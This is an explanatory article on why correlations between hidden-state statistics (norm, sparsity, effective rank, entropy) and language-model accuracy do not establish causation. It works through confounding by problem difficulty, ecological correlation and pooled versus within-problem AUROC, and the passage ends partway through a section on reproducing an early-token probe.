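# Correlation and causation in studies that link activation statistics to language-model accuracy

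## Activation statistics, accuracy and what a causal claim adds

An activation statistic is a single number computed from the vectors inside a language model as it processes text, such as the length of a vector or the share of its size that sits in a few of its entries. Many studies report that such a statistic rises or falls with the model's accuracy on test problems, and some suggest that it is part of the mechanism that produces right and wrong answers. Correlation alone cannot establish that causal role, because many of the same factors affect both the vectors and the accuracy, such as problem difficulty, prompt length and answer format.

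### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, and they work on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions. A learned table gives each token of the prompt a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* runs to thousands in large models. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to every vector. The attention update brings in information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. The feed-forward update transforms the vector at each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write one layer as

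$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

A hidden state is the vector $h_\ell$ that a token has after layer $\ell$. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model of 28 layers produces 2,800 hidden states, so a study has to specify which ones its statistic uses.

Only one hidden state feeds directly into the choice of the next token: the one at the last position after the last layer, or "last hidden state". The model normalizes it, meaning that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

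$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big),$$

where LN is the normalization and *L* the number of layers. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure, which adds a new column of hidden states for every token of the response. Some studies measure their statistic at the last token of the prompt, before the answer has begun. Others follow it through the whole response.

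Because of the final normalization, doubling every entry of the last hidden state barely changes the next-token probabilities. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that implementations add for numerical stability. If the length of that vector before normalization correlates with accuracy, the length itself cannot be changing the next token, so something correlated with it must be. Length can affect the output in earlier layers, because a longer vector there reduces the relative weight of the updates that later layers add.

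### Norm, Top-k energy and effective rank

Take a hidden state with only four coordinates, $h = (4, -2, 2, 1)$. Its norm, or length, is the square root of its summed squares:

$$\|h\| = \sqrt{16 + 4 + 4 + 1} = 5.$$

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) treats this quantity as a signal of reasoning activity. It splits the average hidden state during reasoning into a base part and a reasoning part and assumes that the two are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths then approximately add, so the vector gets longer when the reasoning part appears.

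Top-k energy measures sparsity, the degree to which a few coordinates dominate. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, define it as the share of the squared length that the largest *k* per cent of coordinates carry:

$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those coordinates, ranked by absolute value. In the example the largest 25 per cent is the single coordinate 4, and Top-25% energy is 16/25 = 0.64. Higher means sparser.

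Effective rank runs the other way. The version that Jin and colleagues use starts from each coordinate's share of the energy, $p_i = h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares, divided by the number of coordinates:

$$\text{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Here the shares are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Their entropy is 1.00, its exponential is 2.72, and dividing by four gives 0.68. The energy is spread about as widely as over 2.7 equally strong coordinates. The same study also uses the average absolute value of the coordinates (2.25 in the example), which depends on the scale of the vector.

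"Sparsity" has other definitions. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of coordinates with an absolute value below 0.01. The table applies four of these measures to four small vectors.

| Hidden state | Norm | Top-25% energy | Effective rank, divided by 4 | Share of coordinates below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 2, 1) | 5 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0 |
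| (8, −4, 4, 2) | 10 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Doubling a vector doubles its norm but does not change its Top-k energy or effective rank. The threshold count is the same for the first three vectors, but dividing (4, −2, 2, 1) by 1,000 would change the count from 0 to 1. A rotation can turn (5, 0, 0, 0) into (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) without changing its norm, but it changes Top-k energy and this kind of effective rank because both depend on the axes in which the model stores its vectors.

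A second quantity, also called effective rank, describes a collection of hidden states. The collection's covariance matrix shows how the coordinates vary together, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the variance along the main directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies the entropy formula to the shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_k \lambda_k$ without dividing by *d*. The result ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to *d*, when the variance is equal in every direction. Rotating the axes does not change it.

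Interpreting an effective rank requires knowing both the formula and the set of vectors used. The vectors can come from the tokens of one prompt or from many prompts. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes a closely related entropy both ways, once over the tokens within a prompt and once over a dataset with one averaged vector per prompt. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) uses a different formula, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. For eigenvalues of 16, 4, 4 and 1, the entropy formula gives 2.72 and the ratio gives 25/16, or 1.56.

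Directness describes the path of the hidden states through a response. It is the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden state, divided by the length of the path between them:

$$\text{directness} = \frac{\|h_T - h_1\|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|h_{t+1} - h_t\|},$$

where *t* now counts the *T* tokens of the response, all at the same layer. A path that goes three units in one direction and then four at a right angle covers seven units and ends five from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or 0.71. A straight path scores 1.

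### Accuracy and measures of association

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers. A grading program compares the model's final answer with the reference and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores over a group, which may be all the problems in a benchmark, the problems at one difficulty level, or repeated attempts at one problem. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, can provide 500 separate outcomes or five average accuracies, and the two can give very different correlations with the same activation statistic.

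Pearson's *r* measures how closely two variables follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever one variable always rises with the other, whatever the shape of the curve. For the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 10), rho is 1 and *r* is 0.89. The sparsity study by Jin and colleagues reports an *r* of −0.915 between Top-10% energy and accuracy across the levels of MATH-500.

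For single attempts, many studies use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

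The score can be a statistic with a fixed formula or the output of a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) builds a very simple probe for diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text in repeated passes. It subtracts the average hidden state of failed attempts from that of successful attempts and scores a new attempt by its position along the resulting direction. Wang and colleagues train a logistic regression at every layer to predict which option of a multiple-choice question is correct. They test it on held-out questions and compare it with a rule that always names the most frequent option. These precautions are needed because a probe has a weight for every coordinate and can fit accidents of its training data.

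### Confounders, mediators, colliders and interventions

A diagram of three variables can illustrate the causal vocabulary, with difficulty at the top, the statistic at the lower left and accuracy at the lower right. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) builds its account of regression from the three patterns that such arrows can form.

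A causal diagram can have one arrow from difficulty to the statistic and another from difficulty to accuracy. Difficulty is then a confounder, a common cause of the other two. The statistic and accuracy correlate although neither affects the other, and the correlation vanishes among problems of exactly equal difficulty.

If difficulty instead affects accuracy only through the statistic, the statistic is a mediator, and holding it fixed would block the effect of difficulty. Holding difficulty fixed would not remove the correlation between the statistic and accuracy, provided the statistic still varies among equally hard problems for reasons that don't otherwise affect accuracy.

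Suppose a causal graph has only two arrows, one from difficulty to accuracy and one from the statistic to accuracy. Accuracy is then a collider, and difficulty and the statistic are uncorrelated over all attempts. A researcher who looks only at the failures will still find a correlation, because selecting on a common effect creates an association between its causes. When an easy problem ends in failure, difficulty does not account for the failure, so the statistic is more likely to have had an unfavourable value.

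An intervention, written *do*, sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. The expression $P(\text{correct} \mid S = s)$ is the probability of a correct answer among attempts in which the statistic *S* happened to equal *s*, while $P(\text{correct} \mid do(S = s))$ is the probability if someone sets *S* to *s*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A probe that predicts a behaviour shows that the behaviour can be decoded from a layer, but not that intervening on the layer would change the behaviour. They point out that an accurate probe is equally consistent with an earlier layer affecting both the probed layer and the behaviour.

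### Three claims behind one scatter plot

A study that links an activation statistic to accuracy may make any of three claims. The prediction claim is that knowing the statistic helps predict whether answers are correct. The common-cause claim is that another variable affects both the statistic and accuracy. The intervention claim is that changing the statistic would change accuracy. The last two claims can both be true of the same statistic, and if either is true, so is the prediction claim.

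Invented numbers show how little a plot can do to separate them. Let a benchmark have five difficulty levels, with an average Top-10% energy of 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40 and an accuracy of 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45 per cent. The five points lie on a straight line and *r* is −1. At least three mechanisms generate exactly these points:

- Each level of difficulty adds 0.02 to the energy and separately takes ten points off accuracy. The energy has no effect on accuracy.
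- Each level adds 0.02 to the energy, and each 0.02 of energy takes ten points off accuracy. Difficulty has no other route to accuracy.
- Each level takes five points off directly, and the added energy takes off another five.

Suppose someone could set the energy of the hardest problems, at level 5, to 0.32, the value for level 1. Accuracy on them would stay at 45 per cent if difficulty is purely a common cause of energy and accuracy, rise to 85 per cent if difficulty affects accuracy only through energy, and rise to 65 per cent in the mixed case. More problems at the same five levels would make the averages more precise but would not help distinguish the three mechanisms.

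When a study averages an activation statistic over a whole response, causation can also run from the error to the statistic. A mistake halfway through changes the text that follows, which changes the later hidden states and may produce an unusual average.

### The two arrows of the chain

Many of these studies suggest that difficulty changes the statistic and that the changed statistic lowers accuracy. Each of these two effects needs its own evidence. In a linear model, the effect of difficulty on accuracy through the statistic is the product of the two. For example, if one more level of difficulty adds 0.02 to the energy but the energy has no effect on accuracy, the product is zero, however reliable the 0.02 estimate is.

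Experimenters can test whether difficulty affects an activation statistic by making problems harder and measuring the statistic. For instance, they may add wrong options to a multiple-choice question and find that Top-k energy rises. If accuracy also falls, the experiment does not show that the rise in energy caused the fall, because the extra options may lower accuracy in some other way. To test whether the statistic affects accuracy, experimenters need to change the statistic while keeping the problem the same.

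Psychologists faced this problem long before language-model researchers did. In *Establishing a Causal Chain* (2005), Spencer, Zanna and Fong criticized the overuse of mediational analyses, which typically measure the middle variable and infer its role by regression. They argued that when a proposed process is easy to both manipulate and measure, a series of experiments that demonstrates each link is better. Hidden states are easy to measure and, in models with public weights, easy to overwrite. But "change the statistic" doesn't specify a single intervention, because many different hidden states share any one value of the statistic.

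### Which uses need causation

Many practical applications need only the prediction claim. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warned that statisticians often conflate explanatory power with predictive power. A statistic can be useful for prediction even if it explains nothing. For example, a routing system sends questions that a small model will probably get wrong to a larger one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tests hidden-state statistics, including effective rank, for routing questions in African languages. It fits the predictor on ten languages and applies it to a held-out one. Every method sends the same share of questions to the larger model, so none gains an advantage by using more compute. Jin and colleagues use Top-k energy to pick worked examples whose difficulty matches the question. Both applications can work even if changing the statistic would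 not change an answer.

The information a predictor needs, however, depends on its use. Routing compares different problems, so a statistic that tracks only difficulty is enough if it predicts better than signals that are easier to obtain, such as the text of the question. Choosing the best of several answers to one problem is harder, because all the candidates share the same difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that a score that depends only on the problem gives every candidate the same value, so its AUROC in such comparisons is exactly 0.5, even if it ranks attempts at different problems very well. Early stopping, which cuts off an attempt that looks likely to fail, can use information about the problem's difficulty or about the attempt itself. The first is enough for abandoning hard problems, but telling a failing attempt from a promising one at the same problem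 requires the second.

Using the statistic to explain a failure requires the intervention claim. Attributing a wrong answer to a sparse hidden state implies that a denser one would have made a correct answer more likely. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) therefore treats detecting a feature and testing its causal effect as separate stages of research, and Wang and colleagues decline to interpret their own sparsity and attention measures causally.

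Improving a model by changing the statistic depends on the same causal claim, and also requires knowing the direction of the effect. Jin and colleagues found that sparser states go with lower accuracy. If sparsity causes the lower accuracy, training a model towards denser states should help. For future work, however, they suggest that explicitly training for the kind of sparsity seen on unfamiliar inputs could make models more robust. The correlation is compatible with either proposal.

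## Correlations between averages and correlations between single problems

The correlation of −0.915 between Top-10% energy and accuracy comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Jin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.897 between accuracy and the ℓ1 statistic, the average absolute value of the hidden state's coordinates. The signs differ because sparser hidden states have higher Top-10% energy but lower ℓ1 values, so both correlations link sparser states to lower accuracy.

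### Five points on MATH-500

Both correlations compare difficulty levels, so the 500 problems affect *r* only through five pairs of averages.

Five points leave *r* very uncertain. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* points. For *r* = −0.915, *z* is −1.557, and with *n* = 5 the standard error is 0.707. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −2.943 to −0.172. Converted back, it runs from *r* = −0.99 to *r* = −0.17. For the ℓ1 statistic the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.99. If the same −0.915 came from 500 separate points, the interval would be −0.93 to −0.90.

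The formula assumes that the five levels are a random sample from a larger population of levels, but they are the steps of a grading scale, so the interval is only a rough guide. The order of the steps is also a problem, because if accuracy falls steadily from level 1 to level 5, anything that rises steadily over the same levels will correlate strongly with it. Suppose accuracy is 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45 per cent, and the average prompt has 50, 60, 75, 80 and 100 tokens. Prompt length then correlates with accuracy at −0.99, more strongly than sparsity does.

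An earlier version of the paper described the MATH-500 results as "a coherent causal chain". The current version calls them "a coherent relationship" between difficulty, sparsity and performance, which is closer to what five averages can support.

### Single problems on DeepMath-103K

The same study measures sparsity on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty scores from 1 to 10. The table gives the Pearson correlations between these scores and four activation statistics.

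| Model and layer | ℓ1 statistic | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | −0.076 | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | −0.384 | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | 0.027 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 |

The small values indicate that the correlations were calculated across single problems, because averages that rise steadily with difficulty would give correlations near 1. At the last layer, all eight signs are consistent with the claim that harder problems produce sparser states, but the relation is weak. The square of *r* is the share of the variance in one variable that a linear fit to the other accounts for. For Top-10% energy, this is 1.7 per cent in the 3B model and 7.3 per cent in the 1.5B model.

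If difficulty and sparsity both followed a bell curve, the harder of two randomly drawn problems would also have the sparser hidden state in 54 per cent of pairs at *r* = 0.13 and in 59 per cent at *r* = 0.27, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The MATH-500 correlation of −0.915 relates sparsity to accuracy in a 7B model, while the DeepMath correlations relate sparsity to difficulty scores in two smaller models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of averaging. Both are part of the argument that difficulty, sparsity and accuracy move together, but the relationship between difficulty and sparsity is much weaker for single problems than the MATH-500 plot suggests.

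Large datasets can hide this weakness behind very small p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the two variables were unrelated. It depends on

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},$$

so a large *n* can make up for a small *r*. With 10,000 problems, an *r* of about 0.23 is enough for a p-value of 10<sup>−117</sup>, although the straight line then accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance. An *r* of 0.13 over 10,000 problems has a p-value of about 10<sup>−38</sup>, while the −0.915 over five levels has one of about 0.03. The weaker correlation has by far the smaller p-value, because a p-value measures how hard a result is to attribute to chance, which is a separate matter from how strong the relation is.

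### Ecological correlation

A correlation between group averages is called an ecological correlation. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed how much it can differ from the correlation between individuals. In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of immigrants generally had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.53 across states. Among individuals the correlation was 0.12, meaning that immigrants were slightly more likely than native-born people to be illiterate. The signs differed because immigrants had tended to settle in states where few native-born people were illiterate.

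The same thing can happen with difficulty levels. In the previous section's invented example, average Top-10% energy rises from 0.32 to 0.40 across five levels while accuracy falls from 85 to 45 per cent. Suppose each level has 200 problems, half with an energy 0.10 above the level's average and half 0.10 below it, and the two halves are equally accurate. Sparsity is then unrelated to correctness within each level, but the five averages still lie on a straight line (*r* = −1). Across the 1,000 single problems, *r* is −0.08.

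The two numbers fit together through a general formula:

$$r_{\text{single}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_A} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_A)}.$$

Here $B_S$ is the share of the variance in sparsity that lies between levels, and $B_A$ is the same share for correctness. The correlation $r_{\text{between}}$ compares level averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ compares problems after subtracting their level's average. In the example, $B_S$ is 7.4 per cent and $B_A$ is 8.8 per cent, so the first square root is 0.08. Averaging by level removes the second term, so the averages don't depend on how sparsity and correctness are related within levels. The table varies only this within-level relationship.

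| Accuracy of the sparser half of each level, compared with the denser half | *r* over 5 averages | *r* over 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| 20 points lower | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| 20 points higher | −1.00 | +0.12 |

In the last row, sparser hidden states correlate with better answers to equally hard problems, but a researcher who saw only the five averages would conclude the opposite.

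A real effect can still produce only a small correlation over single problems, because each answer is recorded as just right or wrong. In this example, the difficulty level changes accuracy by as much as 40 points, yet its correlation with correctness is only 0.30 in size. Averaging cancels such noise, so it is useful when the question is about groups. Right-or-wrong scoring cannot explain the weak DeepMath correlations, because the difficulty score has many steps. Errors in the difficulty scores could explain some of the weakness.

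Jin and colleagues present their finding as a dataset-level one and describe the DeepMath result as a consistent relationship at that level. They write that changes in sparsity may be "weak or noisy for individual samples" but become stable after averaging. Their data support this. But a dataset-level finding has fewer uses than a strong relation for single problems would have. It can show that one set of problems is probably harder for the model than another, but it gives little reason to attribute a particular wrong answer to a sparse hidden state. Their method of choosing worked examples sorts single examples by sparsity, so it has to rely on the weaker relation for single problems.

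### The choice of layer and metric

The size of the correlation also depends on where and how a study measures sparsity. Jin and colleagues use the last layer because the relation with difficulty is clearest there. At layer 8 of the 1.5B model, all four Pearson correlations have the opposite sign from those at the last layer. The correlation for top-10% energy goes from 0.271 at the last layer to −0.089 at layer 8, where harder problems have slightly denser states. They conclude that sparsity in intermediate layers is not a reliable proxy for difficulty.

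Choosing the most informative layer is sensible for prediction, but it narrows what the result can explain. If harder problems made the model concentrate its computation on fewer dimensions, one might expect to see this in the middle layers, where the model does much of its work on the problem. An effect that appears only near the end can be explained at least as well by the model's certainty about its next token, which the sparsity of the last hidden state may reflect because that state directly determines the next-token probabilities.

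Choosing a layer after seeing the results also makes it easier to find a strong correlation by chance. With five points and no true relation, the absolute value of *r* exceeds 0.88 in 5 per cent of cases. If a model had 28 layers with independent statistics, at least one would exceed 0.88 in 76 per cent of cases. Real layers share most of their content, so the true risk is lower. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for correlations over thousands of DeepMath problems. Researchers can avoid the issue by picking the layer on one dataset and reporting the correlation on another.

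The choice of metric matters almost as much. The ℓ1 statistic has the strongest correlation with difficulty in the 1.5B model, nearly three times that of effective rank, but the weakest in the 3B model. It also changes with the length of the vector, so part of the −0.384 correlation may come from harder problems producing shorter vectors. The other metrics ignore length, and their correlations in the 1.5B model are smaller.

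All of these metrics count coordinates, and a different way of counting can give the opposite result. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often interpret these entries as concepts. The study finds that unfamiliar inputs, including subtle typos and prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, make language models operate on more concepts. This is compatible with the result of Jin and colleagues, because a vector can have most of its energy in a few coordinates and still combine many dictionary entries. Whether unfamiliar inputs make representations sparser therefore depends on the definition of sparsity.

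### Correlations across models

Some studies use whole models as their data points. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, compared eight open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters: five from the Qwen2.5 family, two LLaMA models and one Mistral model. They ran each on the same 100 generic prompts and cut the prompts off at lengths from 20 to 150 tokens. For each model they recorded three extremes over these lengths:

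- The lowest average entropy of the next-token probabilities. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token.
- The highest effective rank of the last-layer hidden states, in the version based on the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.
- The highest participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ divided by the number of eigenvalues. Like effective rank, it is high when the variance spreads evenly over many directions.

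The accuracy figures came from a public leaderboard, so the hidden states and the benchmark scores were measured on different texts. The activation statistics therefore describe each model in general and are not tied to any particular benchmark problem.

Three statistics and three benchmarks give nine correlations. All nine are negative, between about −0.75 and −0.32, so models with lower uncertainty and more compact hidden states tend to score higher. Only the correlation between entropy and the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard is statistically significant (p = 0.03), before correcting for nine tests. With eight data points, the absolute value of *r* must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Even an *r* of −0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to −0.10.

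More data points of the same kind would not remove the main difficulty, which is that models differ in many ways at once. Larger models generally score higher, and they also have lower entropy: across the eight models, minimum entropy correlates at −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Suppose accuracy correlates with size at 0.85 as well. If size were the only link between entropy and accuracy, the two would then correlate at −0.85 × 0.85 = −0.72. A partial correlation removes this shared part:

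$$r_{EA\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{EA} - r_{EZ}\,r_{AZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EZ}^2)(1-r_{AZ}^2)}},$$

where *E* is entropy, *A* is accuracy and *Z* is size. An observed correlation of −0.80 would shrink to −0.28.

Nearly the same thing happened on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.80 (p = 0.017), but it weakened to −0.29 (p = 0.48) when Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for model size. They conclude that with eight models they cannot separate this correlation from a general effect of scale.

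Other correlations survived the control. The authors built a task called Symbolic Pattern Completion, in which a model continues a sequence such as DYDYDY. With size held constant, scores on it correlated at −0.82 with effective rank and at −0.90 with participation ratio. Size therefore does not explain why models with more compact hidden states do better on this task, but training data and architecture still could. Five of the eight models come from one family and share much of both, so the sample has fewer than eight independent cases. The authors also designed the task with these statistics in mind. On an established bracket-completion task that resembles it, the correlation with effective rank was −0.69 before the control for size and −0.55 after it, and neither was statistically significant.

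The results also depend on measurement choices. In the other new task, a model must settle the meaning of an ambiguous phrase after a hint. Its correlation with minimum entropy is −0.79 with the standard prompt lengths, but in a sensitivity check it was −0.44, −0.60 and −0.87 with prompts of up to 100, 200 and 500 tokens. Using the average over prompt lengths instead of the maximum barely changes the rankings by effective rank, but using the minimum partly reverses them.

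A correlation across models is also a poor guide to what happens inside one model. Among these eight models, a lower effective rank goes with higher benchmark scores. Within the Qwen models that Jin and colleagues studied, a lower effective rank goes with harder problems, which models tend to get wrong. The two studies use different formulas for effective rank, so their results don't conflict directly. Even with the same formula, both results could be true, just as the correlations across states and across individuals were both true in Robinson's data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their results as associational and propose interventions as the next step.

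### Prompt entropy and accuracy

A model's uncertainty while it reads a problem can be almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on that problem, even though unfamiliar wording should be harder to predict and unfamiliar problems should be harder to solve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. For each prompt, they calculated the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the share of correct answers among 64 generated responses. The average rank correlation over MATH-500 and two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 0.0745, and it stayed small throughout further training.

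The 64 responses per problem measure accuracy quite precisely, which makes this a better test than one based on a single right or wrong answer. Averaging over benchmarks is a weakness. Each AIME edition has only 30 problems, so a correlation of up to 0.36 in either direction is compatible with no relation. An average of three such values could also hide correlations of opposite sign.

In the same study, the correlations changed a lot when the data points were stages of training. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model's entropy correlated at −0.89 with its average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at 0.63 with its average accuracy on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, and at 0.09 with its average accuracy on MATH-500. Entropy and accuracy can both drift during training, which can make them correlate even if neither affects the other.

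The correlation between prompt entropy and accuracy was only 0.07 over single problems, but it could still be very strong over the averages of the five MATH-500 levels. In the invented example above, the correlation was −0.08 over single problems and −1 over the five level averages. A study that plotted only the MATH-500 averages could therefore have presented prompt entropy as closely related to accuracy.

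## Problem difficulty as a common cause

Measuring a correlation over single problems avoids the distortions of averaging, but problem difficulty can still produce the correlation. The hidden states at the end of a prompt depend only on the model and the prompt, so they are the same in every attempt at a problem but differ between problems. A probe can use them to recognize kinds of problems, and each problem has its own success rate for a given model. A signal that identifies the problem therefore predicts whether the answer will be correct, even if it contains no information about how a particular attempt is going.

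*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a benchmark mixes easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model mostly gets the easy questions right and the later ones wrong. A correctness probe can then do well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

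An AUROC compares correct attempts with incorrect ones, two at a time. In some of these pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in the others they are at different problems. Bulut uses this split to separate the two sources of a high score. Let $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{diff}}$ be the numbers of the two kinds of pairs, and let $W_{\text{same}}$ and $W_{\text{diff}}$ count the pairs in which the correct attempt has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The ordinary, pooled AUROC is

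$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{W_{\text{same}} + W_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Writing $\lambda = N_{\text{same}}/(N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}})$ for the share of same-problem pairs turns this into a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In a simple example, a model attempts two problems ten times each. It solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Every attempt at the easy problem gets a score of 1, and every attempt at the hard problem gets a score of 0. The ten correct and ten incorrect attempts form 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect attempt.

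| Correct attempt | Incorrect attempt | Pairs | Which attempt scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | The correct one |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | The incorrect one |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, because the 18 ties count as half. The within-problem AUROC is 0.50, the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99, and λ is 0.18. The score cannot distinguish a good attempt from a bad one on the same problem, though someone who saw only the pooled AUROC might conclude that it can.

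The share of same-problem pairs shrinks as a benchmark grows. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems of the same kind, there are 250,000 pairs, and only 900 of them compare attempts at the same problem. Ranking all 900 correctly, with the other comparisons unchanged, would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002, so the pooled number can also hide a real difference between attempts. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero and every comparison is between different problems.

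Researchers can account for problem difficulty in two ways. They can sample several attempts per problem and compute the within-problem AUROC, which works only for problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. Or they can build a question-only baseline, a predictor that uses only the question, and test whether the hidden states improve on it.

### Predicting success from other attempts

To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct, Bulut scored each attempt by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. This pass rate uses neither the hidden states nor the text of the attempt. On 192,315 responses by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though it was based on only one other response for 92 per cent of the problems. Published AUROCs for probes of hidden states are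 between 0.79 and 0.95. The pass rate did similarly well on 64 graduate-level science questions, each attempted 256 times by Llama-3.3-70B, where its AUROC was 0.917.

Leaving out an attempt's own result puts the pass rate at a slight disadvantage, because it ranks incorrect attempts above correct attempts at the same problem. In the two-problem example, a correct attempt at the easy problem has eight correct attempts among the nine others, while the incorrect attempt has nine. This reversed ranking lowers the pooled AUROC in the example from 0.90 to 0.81.

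Unlike a probe tested on new problems, however, the pass rate has the advantage of using the same model's graded answers to the same problem. The AUROC of 0.873 shows that difficulty alone can produce AUROCs in the published range. A separate test is needed to determine whether a particular probe relies on difficulty.

### An early probe, within and across problems

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported that the first four tokens of a response are enough to predict whether it will end in a correct answer. Qwen3-8B answered 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark once each, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. A logistic regression on the final-layer hidden states of the first four tokens reached an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined next-token entropy with response length reached at most 0.59.

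Neither part of that baseline measures question difficulty, which varied a great deal. The model solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. At these rates, a rule that uses only the easy or hard label has an AUROC of 0.77. The probe captured more than this label, because its AUROC was still 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But each group covered two of MATH's five difficulty levels, so a finer measure of difficulty could explain the probe's results within each group.

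The design also rules out comparing different attempts at the same problem. David used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Repeating an attempt would give the same response, so the problem determines the outcome.

Bulut rebuilt the probe on a public dataset. The dataset has 256 sampled responses to each of 128 MATH problems, all from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. He ran the recorded responses through a compressed copy of the model to obtain the hidden states. He used eight responses per problem for the pooled AUROC. For the within-problem AUROC, he used all 5,632 responses to the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

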